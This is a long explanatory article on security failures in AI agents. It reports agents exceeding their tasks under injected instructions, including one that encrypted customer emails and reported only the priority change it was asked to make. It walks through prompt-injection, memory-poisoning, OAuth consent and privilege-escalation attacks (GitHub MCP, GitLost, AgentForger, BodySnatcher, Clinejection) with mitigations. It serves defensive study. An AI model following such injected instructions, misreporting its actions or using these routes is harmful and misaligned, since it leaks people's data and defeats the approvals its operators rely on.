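Database administrators usually restrict a program by giving it a role, a named set of permissions such as reading one table and updating another. As Park notes in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, these permissions typically control which tables an agent can use but not which rows, so an agent whose role can read the customer table can read every customer's record.

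This was often good enough for ordinary software, because a programmer had written the query in advance. The shop's order page always retrieves only the logged-in user's orders, even if its role permits more. An agent with a general query tool writes its queries during the task, partly from text that strangers wrote. No programmer has restricted those queries in advance, so the role is the only limit left.

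In the ticket demonstration, a properly set limit on which tables the agent could access would have been enough. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III* points out that a support agent has no legitimate reason to read stored tokens, so the simplest fix is to deny it access to the whole table that holds them.

Row-level access matters more in another of the company's demonstrations, which simulates a bank's identity check. A customer uploads a passport image, software turns it into text, and an agent copies the details into a database and shows them to the customer for confirmation. The agent needs access to the passport table for this. Hidden text in the attacker's image led it to copy other customers' details into a field of the attacker's record, and the confirmation page displayed them.

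TrendAI recommends row-level security, a PostgreSQL feature that uses a rule on a table to limit each session to the rows it is entitled to. If the rule depended on which customer had uploaded the passport, the same query would return only that customer's record. The demonstration used SQLite, which has no such feature, so a developer would have to enforce the limit in the tool, as Quarkslab did when it took the patient number from the login session.

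Row-level security also does not restrict a role that is exempt from it. In 2025 a team at General Analysis demonstrated a similar ticket attack on an MCP server from Supabase, a database company. Willison reports in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* that the coding assistant used a service role that bypasses every row-level rule. Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that MCP does not bypass these rules, but conceded that the server had operated with higher privileges in this case. The two accounts are compatible because the rules were in force but did not apply to the role the agent used.

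Supabase added that there had been no reported leak of a customer's data through MCP. Its main advice was never to connect an agent directly to production data, the live data of a running business. That is sensible for a developer testing an application, but the shop's support agent couldn't do its job without live orders.

None of this shows how often a model would follow the poisoned instructions. For the passport attack, TrendAI generated 200 different texts and tried each on 13 models. It reports that most of the major vendors had at least one model that leaked something in response to at least one text. A single leak was enough for a vendor to count, so this result doesn't give the chance that a particular attempt works. As with tickets, though, an attacker whose first passport fails can upload another.

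### One token for public and private code

The attacker's text and the valuable data can also be in different places if one token covers both. GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which may be public or private. Outsiders can normally open an issue on a public repository, for instance to report a bug. A developer who connects an agent to GitHub often gives it a token for all their repositories, including the private ones.

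Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) demonstrated this kind of misuse. The researchers set up an account with several private repositories and a public one for a simple game. They placed a poisoned instruction in an issue on the public repository. Then, as the account's owner, they made an ordinary request, asking an agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the issue, fetched information from the private repositories, and put it in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The leaked details included the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America, and the owner's salary.

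The agent ran on Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model, and used the official GitHub MCP server. Invariant Labs found no fault in the server's code, and the attack did not need a malicious tool. GitHub's permission checks also worked, since the owner was allowed to read the private repositories and write to the public one. But no check restricted whether text from a private repository could end up in a public one.

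The owner could have stopped the attack, because Claude Desktop, the application used in the demonstration, asks for approval before each tool call by default. Invariant Labs says many users choose to allow all calls and stop watching. The company sells agent-monitoring tools, so it has a commercial interest in saying this, but Supabase also expects users to tire of approving calls.

GitHub has since changed the server several times:

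- In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that the version it hosts would scan tool calls to public repositories for credentials and block them by default. This could stop an agent from publishing an API key, but a salary is not a credential.
- In December 2025, GitHub (2025) introduced automatic removal of hidden text. An instruction in plain view would pass this filter.
- The same release added an optional lockdown mode. In public repositories, it withholds issues and comments whose authors lack permission to change the code.
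- In January 2026, GitHub (2026) began to match the tools on offer to the permissions of the token. This does not narrow a token that is too broad.

Lockdown mode would have kept the poisoned issue away from the agent in the demonstration, but users have to switch it on, and some cannot because their agents have to read what outsiders write. GitHub lists sorting issues and detecting spam among the tasks for which it is reasonable to switch lockdown off. Lockdown mode has also had a confused deputy flaw of its own. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026), when several people shared a server, the server ran lockdown's checks for all of them with the first person's credentials.

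The same pattern appeared again in July 2026 in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a newer product that runs agents automatically in response to repository events. The security company Noma Labs called its version GitLost. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* describes a workflow that read each newly assigned issue, posted a comment in response, and had read access to the organisation's other repositories. An issue disguised as a sales executive's request got the agent to publish a file from a private repository. The model refused the instruction in one form but followed it in another. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Noma Labs used only its own repositories.

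GitHub had built this product on the assumption that an agent might act against its owner. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the company keeps secrets away from the agent and holds back all its proposed changes until software has checked their type, number and content. But these checks could miss a project description posted in a single comment, because such a workflow normally posts comments and the description contains no secret key for a filter to find.

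Agentic Workflows can also filter what an agent reads by how much the repository's maintainers trust whoever wrote it. GitHub applies this filter to public repositories by default, though it is unclear whether it was active in the GitLost test. By default, the filter still lets the agent read every repository its token covers. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* acknowledges that the filter cannot prevent leaks between repositories. The system labels private data and tracks where it goes, but as of mid-2026 it did not stop that data from being sent somewhere public. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported in July that GitHub had not added the documentation warning that Noma Labs proposed.

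### Whose name is in the log

After the misuse at the shop, the database's audit log will name either the agent or the employee it was acting for, depending on the token. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* warns that the user's name will be on every entry. The entries are accurate, but someone reading them would naturally assume that the account's owner wanted those actions. Even a delegation token, which names both the employee and the agent, doesn't identify who wrote the ticket.

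This can mislead investigators. The shop might question the employee or replace the token, but neither would remove the poisoned ticket. If the ticket is still in the queue, the agent may read it again and do the same thing with the new token.

A third TrendAI demonstration shows that such an attack may leave little evidence. An agent whose only task was to set the priority of support tickets followed instructions in a poisoned ticket and encrypted every customer's email address, using the database's own encryption functions. It then set the ticket's priority and reported doing so, without mentioning the encryption. The log would record the encryption under the agent's account. The attacker could later edit or delete the ticket, which was the clearest evidence of where the instructions came from.

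TrendAI recommends recording each tool call with its complete input and output, the time, and the content that triggered it. When the model outputs a call, its context may contain the standing instructions, the employee's task and ten tickets. The harness can and should save all of this, since a ticket may change later, but it cannot record which text triggered the call, because the model's output depends on all of them together. An investigator has to infer the cause, for example from the fact that only one ticket mentions the stranger whose record the agent opened.

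Recording the author of everything the agent reads would help investigators. GitHub's filter for Agentic Workflows logs the author of each item it removes, but investigators would mostly want to know about the items that got through.

The shop could also plant a fake customer record that no legitimate task would touch, and have the database raise an alarm when anyone opens it. TrendAI suggests this because it works without knowing the attacker's wording. The alarm would probably catch an agent that copied the whole table, but not one that looked up a single real customer.

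### Whether this is ordinary over-permissioning

Many engineers would say these agents had too much access. In the Hacker News discussion *GitHub MCP exploited*, one commenter argued that anyone who gives a language model a credential should assume the model may do whatever the credential allows. The commenter added that GitHub already offers tokens limited to a single repository. Expert Insights blames GitLost on an over-permissioned workflow and a guardrail that attackers could bypass with the right wording. GitHub's documentation supports this view, since a workflow can read other repositories only if its owner supplies a token for them.

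The claim fits all the main cases.

| Case | Narrower permission that would have stopped it | What a poisoned instruction could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Stored tokens in ticket comments | No access to the token table | Disclose other data that the agent needs for its replies |
| Encrypted email addresses | Write access to ticket priorities only | Set the wrong priorities |
| Passport details | Access to the current customer's row only | Put false details in the attacker's own record |
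| Invariant Labs' GitHub demonstration | A token for the public repository only | Propose bad changes to the public code |
| GitLost | No token for other repositories | Post misleading comments |

The encryption case also looks like over-permissioning. The agent was authorised to update the column with the email addresses, which an agent that only sets priorities has no need to change. TrendAI cites that authorisation as the reason permissions on tables and operations would not have been sufficient, but its own recommended design would let the agent write only to the priority column.

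A support employee at a shop can open any customer's record. The shop tolerates this because she is unlikely to send one customer's address to another just because a ticket tells her to. An agent with the same access lacks most of her judgement, so an access review that was adequate for employees may approve far too much for an agent.

Some tasks also require an agent to have access to both untrusted content and private data. A developer may want an agent to investigate a bug that a stranger reported in a public repository but whose cause is in private code. The agent needs a token for both repositories to do this, and that token also lets it leak the private code. Invariant Labs proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session, which would have stopped the attack it demonstrated but would also rule out this task. The developer would need policy checks on individual calls, so that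 the agent could read both repositories but not publish private material.

TrendAI suggests dividing such work between two agents. The first reads the tickets and has no permission to write. It passes a ticket number and a priority from one to three to the second agent, which can change only the priority. A poisoned ticket can then do very little, because a number from one to three cannot carry an instruction or stolen data. The shop cannot restrict its replies to customers in the same way, because a useful reply needs sentences.

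Even the smallest workable permission leaves some room for misuse. Suppose the support agent can see only the record of the customer who wrote the ticket, and can refund only that customer's order, up to its price. If the shop identifies the customer reliably, a poisoned ticket can no longer expose another customer's record, but it can still get the agent to refund a parcel that arrived on time. The agent needs permission to issue such refunds because some parcels really are lost.

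## Corruption of consent, login and delegation steps

An undeserved refund costs the shop the price of one parcel. An attacker can gain much more by corrupting a step that grants or passes on authority, such as a consent screen, a login check or a request from one agent to another. One success can give the attacker continuing access without sending another ticket.

### One consent reused for another client

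Suppose an outside company runs the shop's billing system, and the support manager's agent reaches it through an MCP proxy server, which forwards requests to another company's service. Many agents and applications may use the same proxy. The proxy presents the same client ID (the identifier of an OAuth client) for all of them, so the billing company's authorization server cannot distinguish them.

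Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains how an attacker can exploit this. When the manager first connects, she logs in to the billing company and approves the proxy on a consent screen. The company's authorization server stores a cookie in her browser so she doesn't have to approve the proxy again. The attacker then registers a new client with the proxy, gives their own address as the destination for the authorization code, and sends the manager a link that starts a login for that client. When she clicks it, the authorization server finds the cookie and skips the consent screen. The proxy sends its code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and can then use the billing system as the manager.

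The manager thinks she has only opened a link. The billing company's server treats the request as a repeat of one she approved, because its record lists the proxy but not the client behind it. The proxy is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because it uses a permission she gave for one client on behalf of another. The attack does not involve a language model, so it would work even if a model ignored every poisoned instruction.

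The attack requires four conditions:

- the proxy uses one fixed client ID with the other company's authorization server;
- the proxy lets new clients register themselves automatically, a feature called dynamic client registration;
- the authorization server remembers consent in a cookie;
- the proxy does not ask for consent to each client before it sends the user on.

A proxy's developer can't control the other company's cookies and may have to use the fixed ID, because that company's server may not support automatic registration. The guidance therefore focuses on adding the missing consent step. A proxy must keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check it before forwarding anyone. Its own consent page must name the client, list the access it is requesting and show the address that will receive the code. If the proxy stores the user's decision in a cookie, the cookie must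 be tied to that specific client, or the proxy will repeat the billing company's mistake.

Cloudflare, which supplies software for building such proxies, also tells developers to add their own consent dialog. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) deprecated dynamic client registration in its July 28, 2026 version, but the attack still works on vulnerable proxies that support this feature. The MCP authorization specification (2026) also requires authorization servers to display the host name to which the user will return. This would not help the manager, because she sees no screen in this attack.

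### Agents that ask for consent

A consent screen also fails if the user misunderstands who is asking. Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (2025) shows how an attacker can create that misunderstanding by using an agent as bait rather than attacking it.

Users of Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for building chat agents, can publish an agent on a demonstration page at a Microsoft address, where it looks much like Microsoft's own assistants. Researchers built an agent whose login button led to the consent screen for an application they controlled. After a user approved the application and logged in, the agent received the user's token and forwarded it to an outside server. The user could then chat with the agent as normal. The user's network traffic showed no connection to the attacker, because Microsoft's servers sent the token.

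In one of Datadog's examples, the user believes she is signing in to a Microsoft assistant but gives an unknown application permission to read, change and send her email and to read and change her notes. The application requests these permissions openly. TechRadar's *Experts warn Microsoft Copilot Studio agents are being hijacked* reports that Microsoft acknowledged the technique and classed it as social engineering. The article lists multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, among the mitigations, but the victim logs in herself and would normally supply that proof too.

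An attacker's access depends mainly on the company's consent policy. In July 2025 Microsoft introduced a default policy that stopped ordinary users from approving access to files and sites. It still let them approve access to mail, chats, calendars and notes for applications registered inside their own organisation. Microsoft lets ordinary users register such applications by default, so an attacker who controlled any ordinary account there could do the same. Microsoft then announced a change for late October 2025 that, according to Datadog, would leave only the notes permission open to this attack.

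Administrators who manage applications are exempt from these policies. They can approve any permission a user can delegate, for any application, including one registered by an attacker with no access to the company. The people whose approval is most useful to an attacker therefore have the least protection, and Datadog can only advise them to be careful.

Datadog also recommends that companies adopt a stricter consent policy, stop ordinary users from registering applications, and monitor new consents and changes to an agent's login process. But monitoring may miss some events. In a follow-up, Datadog Security Labs found that Copilot Studio did not consistently log two of the four kinds it had examined.

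### A link that created an agent

OpenAI's Workspace Agents let employees build agents in ChatGPT that use their email, calendars, files and chat. Normally an employee describes the agent, connects its tools, decides which actions need approval, tests it and publishes it. In June 2026 Zenity Labs reported to OpenAI that one link could take the builder through all of these steps. It called the flaw AgentForger.

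The builder's web page accepted an opening instruction as part of its address. It submitted the instruction immediately from the account of whoever had opened the link, without waiting for them to read it and press a button. An attacker could therefore write an instruction and have an employee issue it with one click. This is a form of cross-site request forgery, an older attack in which a link or web page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request that the user did not intend. Such attacks usually forge a single action, but here the forged request went to a builder that could carry out many.

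The targeted employee had to be logged in to ChatGPT, have access to Workspace Agents and have at least one service, such as Outlook or Slack, already connected. No new consent screen appeared because of that existing connection. She had approved ChatGPT's access to her mailbox for her own use, and the builder attached the same access to the attacker's agent.

In the demonstration, the builder created an agent from a template, connected it to the victim's services and published it. The builder also changed the approval setting for Outlook so the agent could send email without asking, and staggered several hourly schedules so the agent would run every five minutes. Finally, the builder started a preview, which immediately ran the agent on the victim's real accounts. On each scheduled run, the agent checked the victim's inbox for messages from the attacker, carried out the tasks in them and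 emailed back the results. The scheduled runs continued after the victim closed the page.

When the victim clicked to open what she believed was an ordinary ChatGPT page, she gave the attacker continuing use of her connected accounts through an agent that appeared to be her own.

Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (July 23, 2026) says the researchers tried about a dozen uses of the forged agent. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* describes several. The agent listed the organisation's staff, projects and meetings, and found a board presentation and a file of employees' pay. It searched Slack for passwords and emailed the attacker a username and password for a database, which would still work if the victim deleted the agent. It also wrote to colleagues in the victim's name, asking them to log in on a page the attacker controlled.

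SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* calls the forged agent invisible. This seems a little strong, because the builder was open in the victim's browser while it worked. But an employee expecting the template promised in the demonstration's email might well have mistaken the activity for normal setup.

OpenAI fixed the flaw on June 8, four days after the report, by removing the part of the address that carried the instruction. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports that nobody detected any abuse. Zenity says that every organisation using Workspace Agents with connected services was exposed until the fix. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* explains that the feature was off for Enterprise customers at launch unless an administrator enabled it, so not every business customer was exposed.

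Zenity Labs identifies a second cause, that the builder let the same instruction change the approval settings and the schedule. Removing the text from the address closes one route into the builder, but Zenity mentions no change to what an instruction can do once it gets there. An approval requirement offers little protection if the instruction it is meant to check can switch it off. If the builder had asked the employee to confirm separately before changing the approval settings, the forged agent could not have sent email without her noticing.

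### False preferences in an agent's memory

An attacker can also weaken a login check long before anyone uses it. Some agents save notes between sessions, including their users' preferences. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page that tells an agent to remember that its user prefers to skip the second proof of identity at login. The agent stores this as the user's own preference and skips the step in later sessions, although the user never approved it and the attacker planted the text only once.

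A preference like this can affect only a check that the agent performs or can skip. A bank's server that requires a second code will still require it, whatever the agent remembers. But suppose the shop's support agent has to send a code to a customer's existing email address before changing that address. A poisoned ticket leads it to store a note saying that people who write through the support form are already verified. A month later, the attacker writes in as another customer and asks for a new address, and the agent skips the code. The attacker then requests a password reset, which goes to the new address, and logs in as that customer. SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026), a commentary by the engineer Nik Kale, describes a similar sequence of an address change and a password reset. He points out that every tool call in it can pass validation even though nobody asked for any of them.

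Dash and colleagues tested memory poisoning in general on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. Their 3,240 test cases covered six kinds of attack. In each case the agent worked on an ordinary task that included poisoned content, such as an email or a file. A separate model then checked whether the agent had stored the attacker's message. If it had, the researchers asked a related question in a new session and checked whether the false memory affected the response.

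The paper gives the rate for this second stage only among cases that passed the first. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts in which the agent both stored the false memory and later acted on it or repeated it:

| How the attacker gets the memory stored | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: stored and used later | HERMES: stored | HERMES: stored and used later |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
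| A direct instruction to remember it | 18% | 8% | 43% | 37% |
| An instruction that takes effect when the user gives a common reply, such as agreeing | 68% | 9% | 76% | 70% |
| Repetition, so that the agent keeps it when it summarises a long session | 45% | 5% | 85% | 60% |
| A false fact that looks worth keeping | 8% | 0.5% | 65% | 27% |
| A false record of a successful task | 32% | 4% | 73% | 26% |
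| A harmful step in a task that the agent saves as a skill | not applicable | not applicable | 58% | 36% |

The simple average of this across the attack types is about 5 per cent of attempts on OpenClaw and 43 per cent on HERMES. Both agents ran the same model, so the difference comes from how they handle memory. HERMES saves notes more readily and puts them in the context at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves a note only when the agent searches its memory.

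The false login preference belongs in the table's first row, but the researchers did not report authentication results separately. Their test also counted responses that merely reflected the attacker's message, so the figures do not show how often an agent would skip a real login check. Other models may behave differently. For email, Slack and web pages, the researchers gave the agent the poisoned text directly, labelled as untrusted, instead of letting it fetch the text with a tool. The label may have made the agents more careful than they would be in normal use.

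The best of four filters designed to detect prompt injection, PromptArmor, caught 68 per cent of the attacks and raised false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless inputs. It caught 84 per cent of the attacks with recognisable signs, such as a command to remember something, but only 43 per cent of those that looked like ordinary information. For example, a planted document might say that employees should re-enter their passwords at a certain address when the wireless network fails, and a filter cannot determine from the wording whether that is the company's policy.

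Dash and colleagues recommend stricter rules about what an agent may store and a record of where each memory came from. At the shop, the tool that changes email addresses could itself require the code, so the agent's memory would not affect the check.

### Work passed to a more powerful agent

An agent that lacks the tools for a task may be able to ask another agent to do it. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run their help desks and other internal work, and its Now Assist agents can find and recruit each other this way. In 2025 Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which sells security software for cloud applications, showed how a poisoned ticket could exploit the feature.

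Costello set up one agent that sorted and summarised tickets and another that could read, create and change records. He also created a user who could submit tickets but not read other people's. This user submitted a ticket with an instruction to copy the contents of someone else's ticket into it. When an administrator asked the first agent to deal with the poisoned ticket, the platform called the second agent to do the copying. The user could then read the stolen text in their own ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

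The sorting agent only passed on a request. By default, Now Assist agents run with the rights of the person who started the conversation, so the second agent carried out the request as the administrator. No party transferred a permission, so the sorting agent did not gain the second agent's tools, and the ticket's author did not gain the administrator's rights. The administrator thought she had asked for a ticket to be sorted, but the second agent treated the copying as part of her task.

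The same technique can also give an attacker lasting access. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give the administrator role to an account that represented the attacker. That account would keep the role after the conversation ended and someone deleted the ticket.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. Costello agreed in part, telling The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, that this was "expected behavior" under certain default settings and not a bug in the AI. By default, agents published to the same channel join one team and can discover each other, so an administrator could connect a harmless agent to a powerful one without realising it.

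AppOmni recommends placing agents with different duties in separate teams and requiring a person to approve actions that change records or send email. It sells a product that monitors these agents, and it does not report how often the attack succeeds. Separate teams still seem a sound precaution, because they limit what a manipulated agent can request, however often the manipulation succeeds. Under Willison and Bista's rule, an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. This would also have blocked the copying, because the ticket's author had no right to read the other ticket.

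### An email address accepted as proof of identity

In October 2025 Costello found a different flaw in ServiceNow's platform, and AppOmni named the flaw BodySnatcher. The platform accepted the attacker as an administrator, who could give the agent orders directly, with no need for a prompt injection hidden in a ticket.

ServiceNow lets outside programs, such as a company's chat application, pass messages to its chatbot. The outside program proves its identity with a secret, and the platform then links each message to a user's account. For a new set of connections meant for AI agents, ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer. These connections also accepted an email address as proof of the user's identity. Anyone who had the secret and knew an administrator's email address could therefore send messages that the platform accepted as the administrator's, without a password or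 a second login factor.

AppOmni considered these two mistakes alone a relatively small risk. An attacker could send a misleading message to human support staff but wouldn't receive the replies. The danger came from an example agent supplied by ServiceNow, which could create records in any table, including those for user accounts and roles. Posing as an administrator, Costello told the agent to create a new account and give it the administrator role. He then set a password through the ordinary reset page and logged in.

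The agent asked for confirmation before each change. Costello could not see the questions, but he could predict them and send his approval, which the platform accepted as the administrator's. Human approval, which AppOmni had recommended as a defense against poisoned tickets, does not work if the attacker can answer as the approver.

AppOmni reported the flaw on October 23, 2025. A week later, ServiceNow changed the shared secret and removed the example agent. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the public record of the flaw, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. According to CyberScoop, ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix.

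AppOmni warns that customers may have built equally powerful agents or set up equally weak account linking themselves. It advises them to switch off agents they do not use and to require a second factor whenever the platform links an outside user to an account. The second factor would have stopped this attack at the impersonation stage. The attack worked as long as the example agent was active, even if the agent was not available in any chat channel.

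## How a limited foothold becomes a full breach

BodySnatcher was dangerous because its mistakes formed a chain that ended in a real administrator account. Working out how much damage a foothold could do requires following every such chain, and a little mathematics helps.

### Reach in a graph

We can represent the ways an attacker could gain further control as a graph. Its nodes are everything the attacker might come to control, including identities (such as employees' accounts, service accounts and agents), credentials, data stores, and jobs, which are programs that run automatically. An arrow, called an edge, goes from node u to node v whenever control of u gives control of v. An attacker controls a credential if they can use it, a store if they can read or change its contents, and a job if they can decide what it runs. If reading a store gives control of different nodes than changing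 it does, representing the store as two nodes is clearer.

The reach of a foothold f, written R(f), is the set of all nodes that the attacker can get to from f by following edges, including f itself. To compute it, start with f, add every node that an edge from the set points to, and repeat until a round adds nothing new. If P is the set of nodes that the containment is meant to protect, then containment holds only if

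R(f) ∩ P = ∅

which means that no protected node is in the reach.

Suppose the shop's support agent can read only the record of the customer who wrote the ticket, but an employee has left a password for the billing system in the notes on that record. The agent can read the password and use it to reach the billing system, even though its only permission is to read that one record. Someone who reviewed only the agent's permissions would miss this path, because the password isn't listed among them.

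An access review often covers only what an agent can use directly, which is the first round of the calculation. The size of that round is a poor predictor of the agent's final reach. If an agent holds two credentials, and each node it reaches leads to two more, its reach after five rounds can contain 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 nodes, counting the agent itself.

Some edges are uncertain because, for instance, the model may not follow the instructions in a poisoned ticket. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 per cent, this chance passes 95 per cent after about 300 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and an employee may notice 300 strange tickets, but treating the edge as certain is prudent when sending tickets takes almost no effort.

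Other steps require two things at once, like the secret and the email address in BodySnatcher. A designer can add a node for the pair, which the attacker controls only after getting both. Drawing a plain edge from either one would overstate the attacker's reach, but this is safer than leaving out a real edge, which would understate it. The true reach may well be larger than the calculated one, which includes only the connections that somebody knew about.

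### The Cline triage agent

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool that developers install as a code editor extension or a command-line program. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added an agent to sort the issues people open on the project's GitHub repository and write first responses. Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) describes how a stranger could use one of those issues to reach Cline's production releases, the versions that ordinary users install. Cline had recently reached 5 million installs.

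The agent ran as an automated job on GitHub and had two credentials: a repository token that could read the code and write to issues, and a key for the Claude model it ran on. From these credentials alone, one would expect an attacker to post some misleading comments and perhaps run up a large bill for the model.

The foothold was easy to get. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue. The job placed the issue's title directly in the model's context, and the agent had permission to run commands. Khan tested a poisoned title on a copy of the repository, using his own model key. The agent ran his code in every attempt, though he does not say how many he made.

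The larger problem was a cache, where jobs store files to avoid downloading them again. On GitHub, every job that runs on a repository's main branch can write to the same cache, even if it does not need one. Another Cline job, which published a test version each night, ran software components from the cache while it had access to Cline's publishing credentials. An attacker who controlled the triage job could therefore gain control of the nightly job, although neither job had any permission over the other.

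GitHub only partly protected against this. A job cannot overwrite an existing cache entry, and the triage job had no permission to delete one. However, GitHub itself deletes old entries when a cache grows too large, and in November 2025 it began to do so immediately instead of once a day. By overfilling the cache, an attacker could therefore make GitHub delete entries that the attacker had no permission to delete, which makes the clean-up process another confused deputy.

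The nightly job held three publishing tokens. Two were for the VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX, which distribute extensions for code editors, and the third was for npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. All three could publish production releases, though they looked like credentials for test versions only. Both extension marketplaces issue tokens to a publisher, not for a particular extension, and Cline published its test and production versions as the same publisher. The npm token was limited to one package, but Cline used that package for both versions. Many users' editors would automatically install a new production release of the extension.

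The whole path, with the repair for each edge, looks like this:

| Edge | Why control passed along it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Any GitHub user → triage agent | The model received the text of every new issue | Cline removed the triage job |
| Triage agent → triage job | The agent could run commands | Khan proposed allowing only file reading and a few GitHub operations |
| Triage job → model key | The job needed the key to run the agent | Cline removed the job and replaced the key |
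| Triage job → shared cache | Every job on the main branch can write to it | None, since GitHub works this way |
| Shared cache → nightly job | The nightly job ran components from the cache | Cline stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials |
| Nightly job → publishing tokens | The job used the tokens to publish | For npm, Cline replaced the stored token with an identity that belongs to the job |
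| Publishing tokens → production releases | Test and production versions shared a publisher or package | Khan proposed separate names and credentials for test versions |
| Production releases → users' computers | Many editors update extensions automatically | Khan advised users to switch automatic updates off |

The known route to the production releases was a single chain of steps, so fixing any one of them would have stopped this attack, but the fixes differ in what else they prevent. Removing the triage job protects Cline from strangers who write malicious issues, but an attacker who takes over another job could still use the cache to reach the releases. Keeping the cache out of release jobs closes that path whichever job the attacker starts from. Separate credentials for test versions would help protect production releases even if an attacker took over the nightly job, but people who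 had installed the test version would still be at risk.

If two paths lead to the same protected node, cutting one edge blocks both only if they share that edge. It therefore often makes sense to start with edges close to the protected node, where many paths meet. For example, a company usually has far more places where strangers can write text than credentials that can publish its software.

In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, Rizwan (2026) identifies two things beyond the attacker's reach. The plugin for JetBrains, another family of code editors, has its own repository and publishing credentials, and the attacker had no path to either. The source code was also safe because the triage job's token could not change it. Least privilege protected the source code but could not protect the releases, since anyone with a publishing token can publish a package that does not match the source code.

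Cline told Khan that production releases had required a maintainer's approval and that this had reduced the exposure. The requirement probably did make the production job harder to misuse, but it applied only to that job on GitHub. npm would accept a valid publishing token from anyone who held it, so the attacker was able to bypass the approval.

### The unauthorized release

Khan reported the flaw privately on January 1, 2026. He followed up by email and messaged Cline's chief executive, but got no substantive reply. He published his findings on February 9. Cline removed the triage job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

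Cline replaced the tokens for the two extension marketplaces correctly, but for npm someone deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Rizwan explains that Cline checked the result on npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one. On February 10 an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have working npm and Open VSX credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every old token.

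At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, an unknown party used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The release differed from the previous one only in its version number and in installing OpenClaw, the open-source agent, on the user's computer. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the right token. It regards the release as benign because OpenClaw is a legitimate project, and it found no sign that anyone had accessed user data.

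The security vendor Socket, quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, put the program's downloads at around 90,000 a week. That is an average of about 4,300 every eight hours, though not every download is by a new user or of the latest version. The harm was small because of what the attacker chose to add. SafeDep, which sells package-checking tools, points out in *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* that the same mechanism could have delivered a program that steals credentials.

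Nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker got the npm token. The triage agent is the most obvious route, and Khan found unusual failures in the nightly job between January 31 and February 3 that matched the traces of a cache-poisoning tool he had written. He says he did not test on Cline's own repository, so somebody else had probably tampered with the cache, but he could not tell whether that person had come in through the triage agent. According to the incident database, the attacker "reportedly exploited" the agent, while SafeDep says the exact method is unconfirmed. SafeDep's account fits the evidence better. The route through the agent existed, its first step worked on a copy of the repository, and someone later used a token that could be reached that way, but this does not establish that the attacker took that route.

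If the failures mark the theft, it came 30 days after Cline received Khan's report, and Cline could have prevented it. By February 9, the repairs to the triage job and the cache may have been too late. In the graph, a copied token becomes a new foothold, so cutting the edges that led to it no longer helps and only revoking it does.

### Paths through suppliers

When an employee connects an outside application to a work account, the application's supplier stores a token for that account. This creates a path from the supplier's systems to the employer's. The employer can close that path by revoking the token, but it cannot see or fix the paths inside the supplier's systems that lead to the token.

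Attackers used such edges in three large incidents in 2025 and 2026. No public account establishes that any of these incidents began with poisoned instructions, so they are evidence only about the later stages. An attacker who gained a similar foothold by poisoning an agent could have followed the same edges.

The first involved Drift, an AI chatbot from the sales software company Salesloft. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where companies keep records of their own customers. Salesloft said in a statement, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, that an attacker had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025. The attacker downloaded material from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows. They then entered Drift's environment at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections. CyberScoop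 reported that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account.

From August 8 to at least August 18, the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the investigation. The attacker then searched the data for more credentials, including AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google's investigators think that collecting credentials was the main purpose. The attacker also queried support cases, and if a customer had pasted a key into one, the attacker could use it to reach another system.

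SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025) reports that the theft affected hundreds of Salesforce customer accounts and did not exploit any flaw in the core platform. By September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected, according to The Hacker News (2025).

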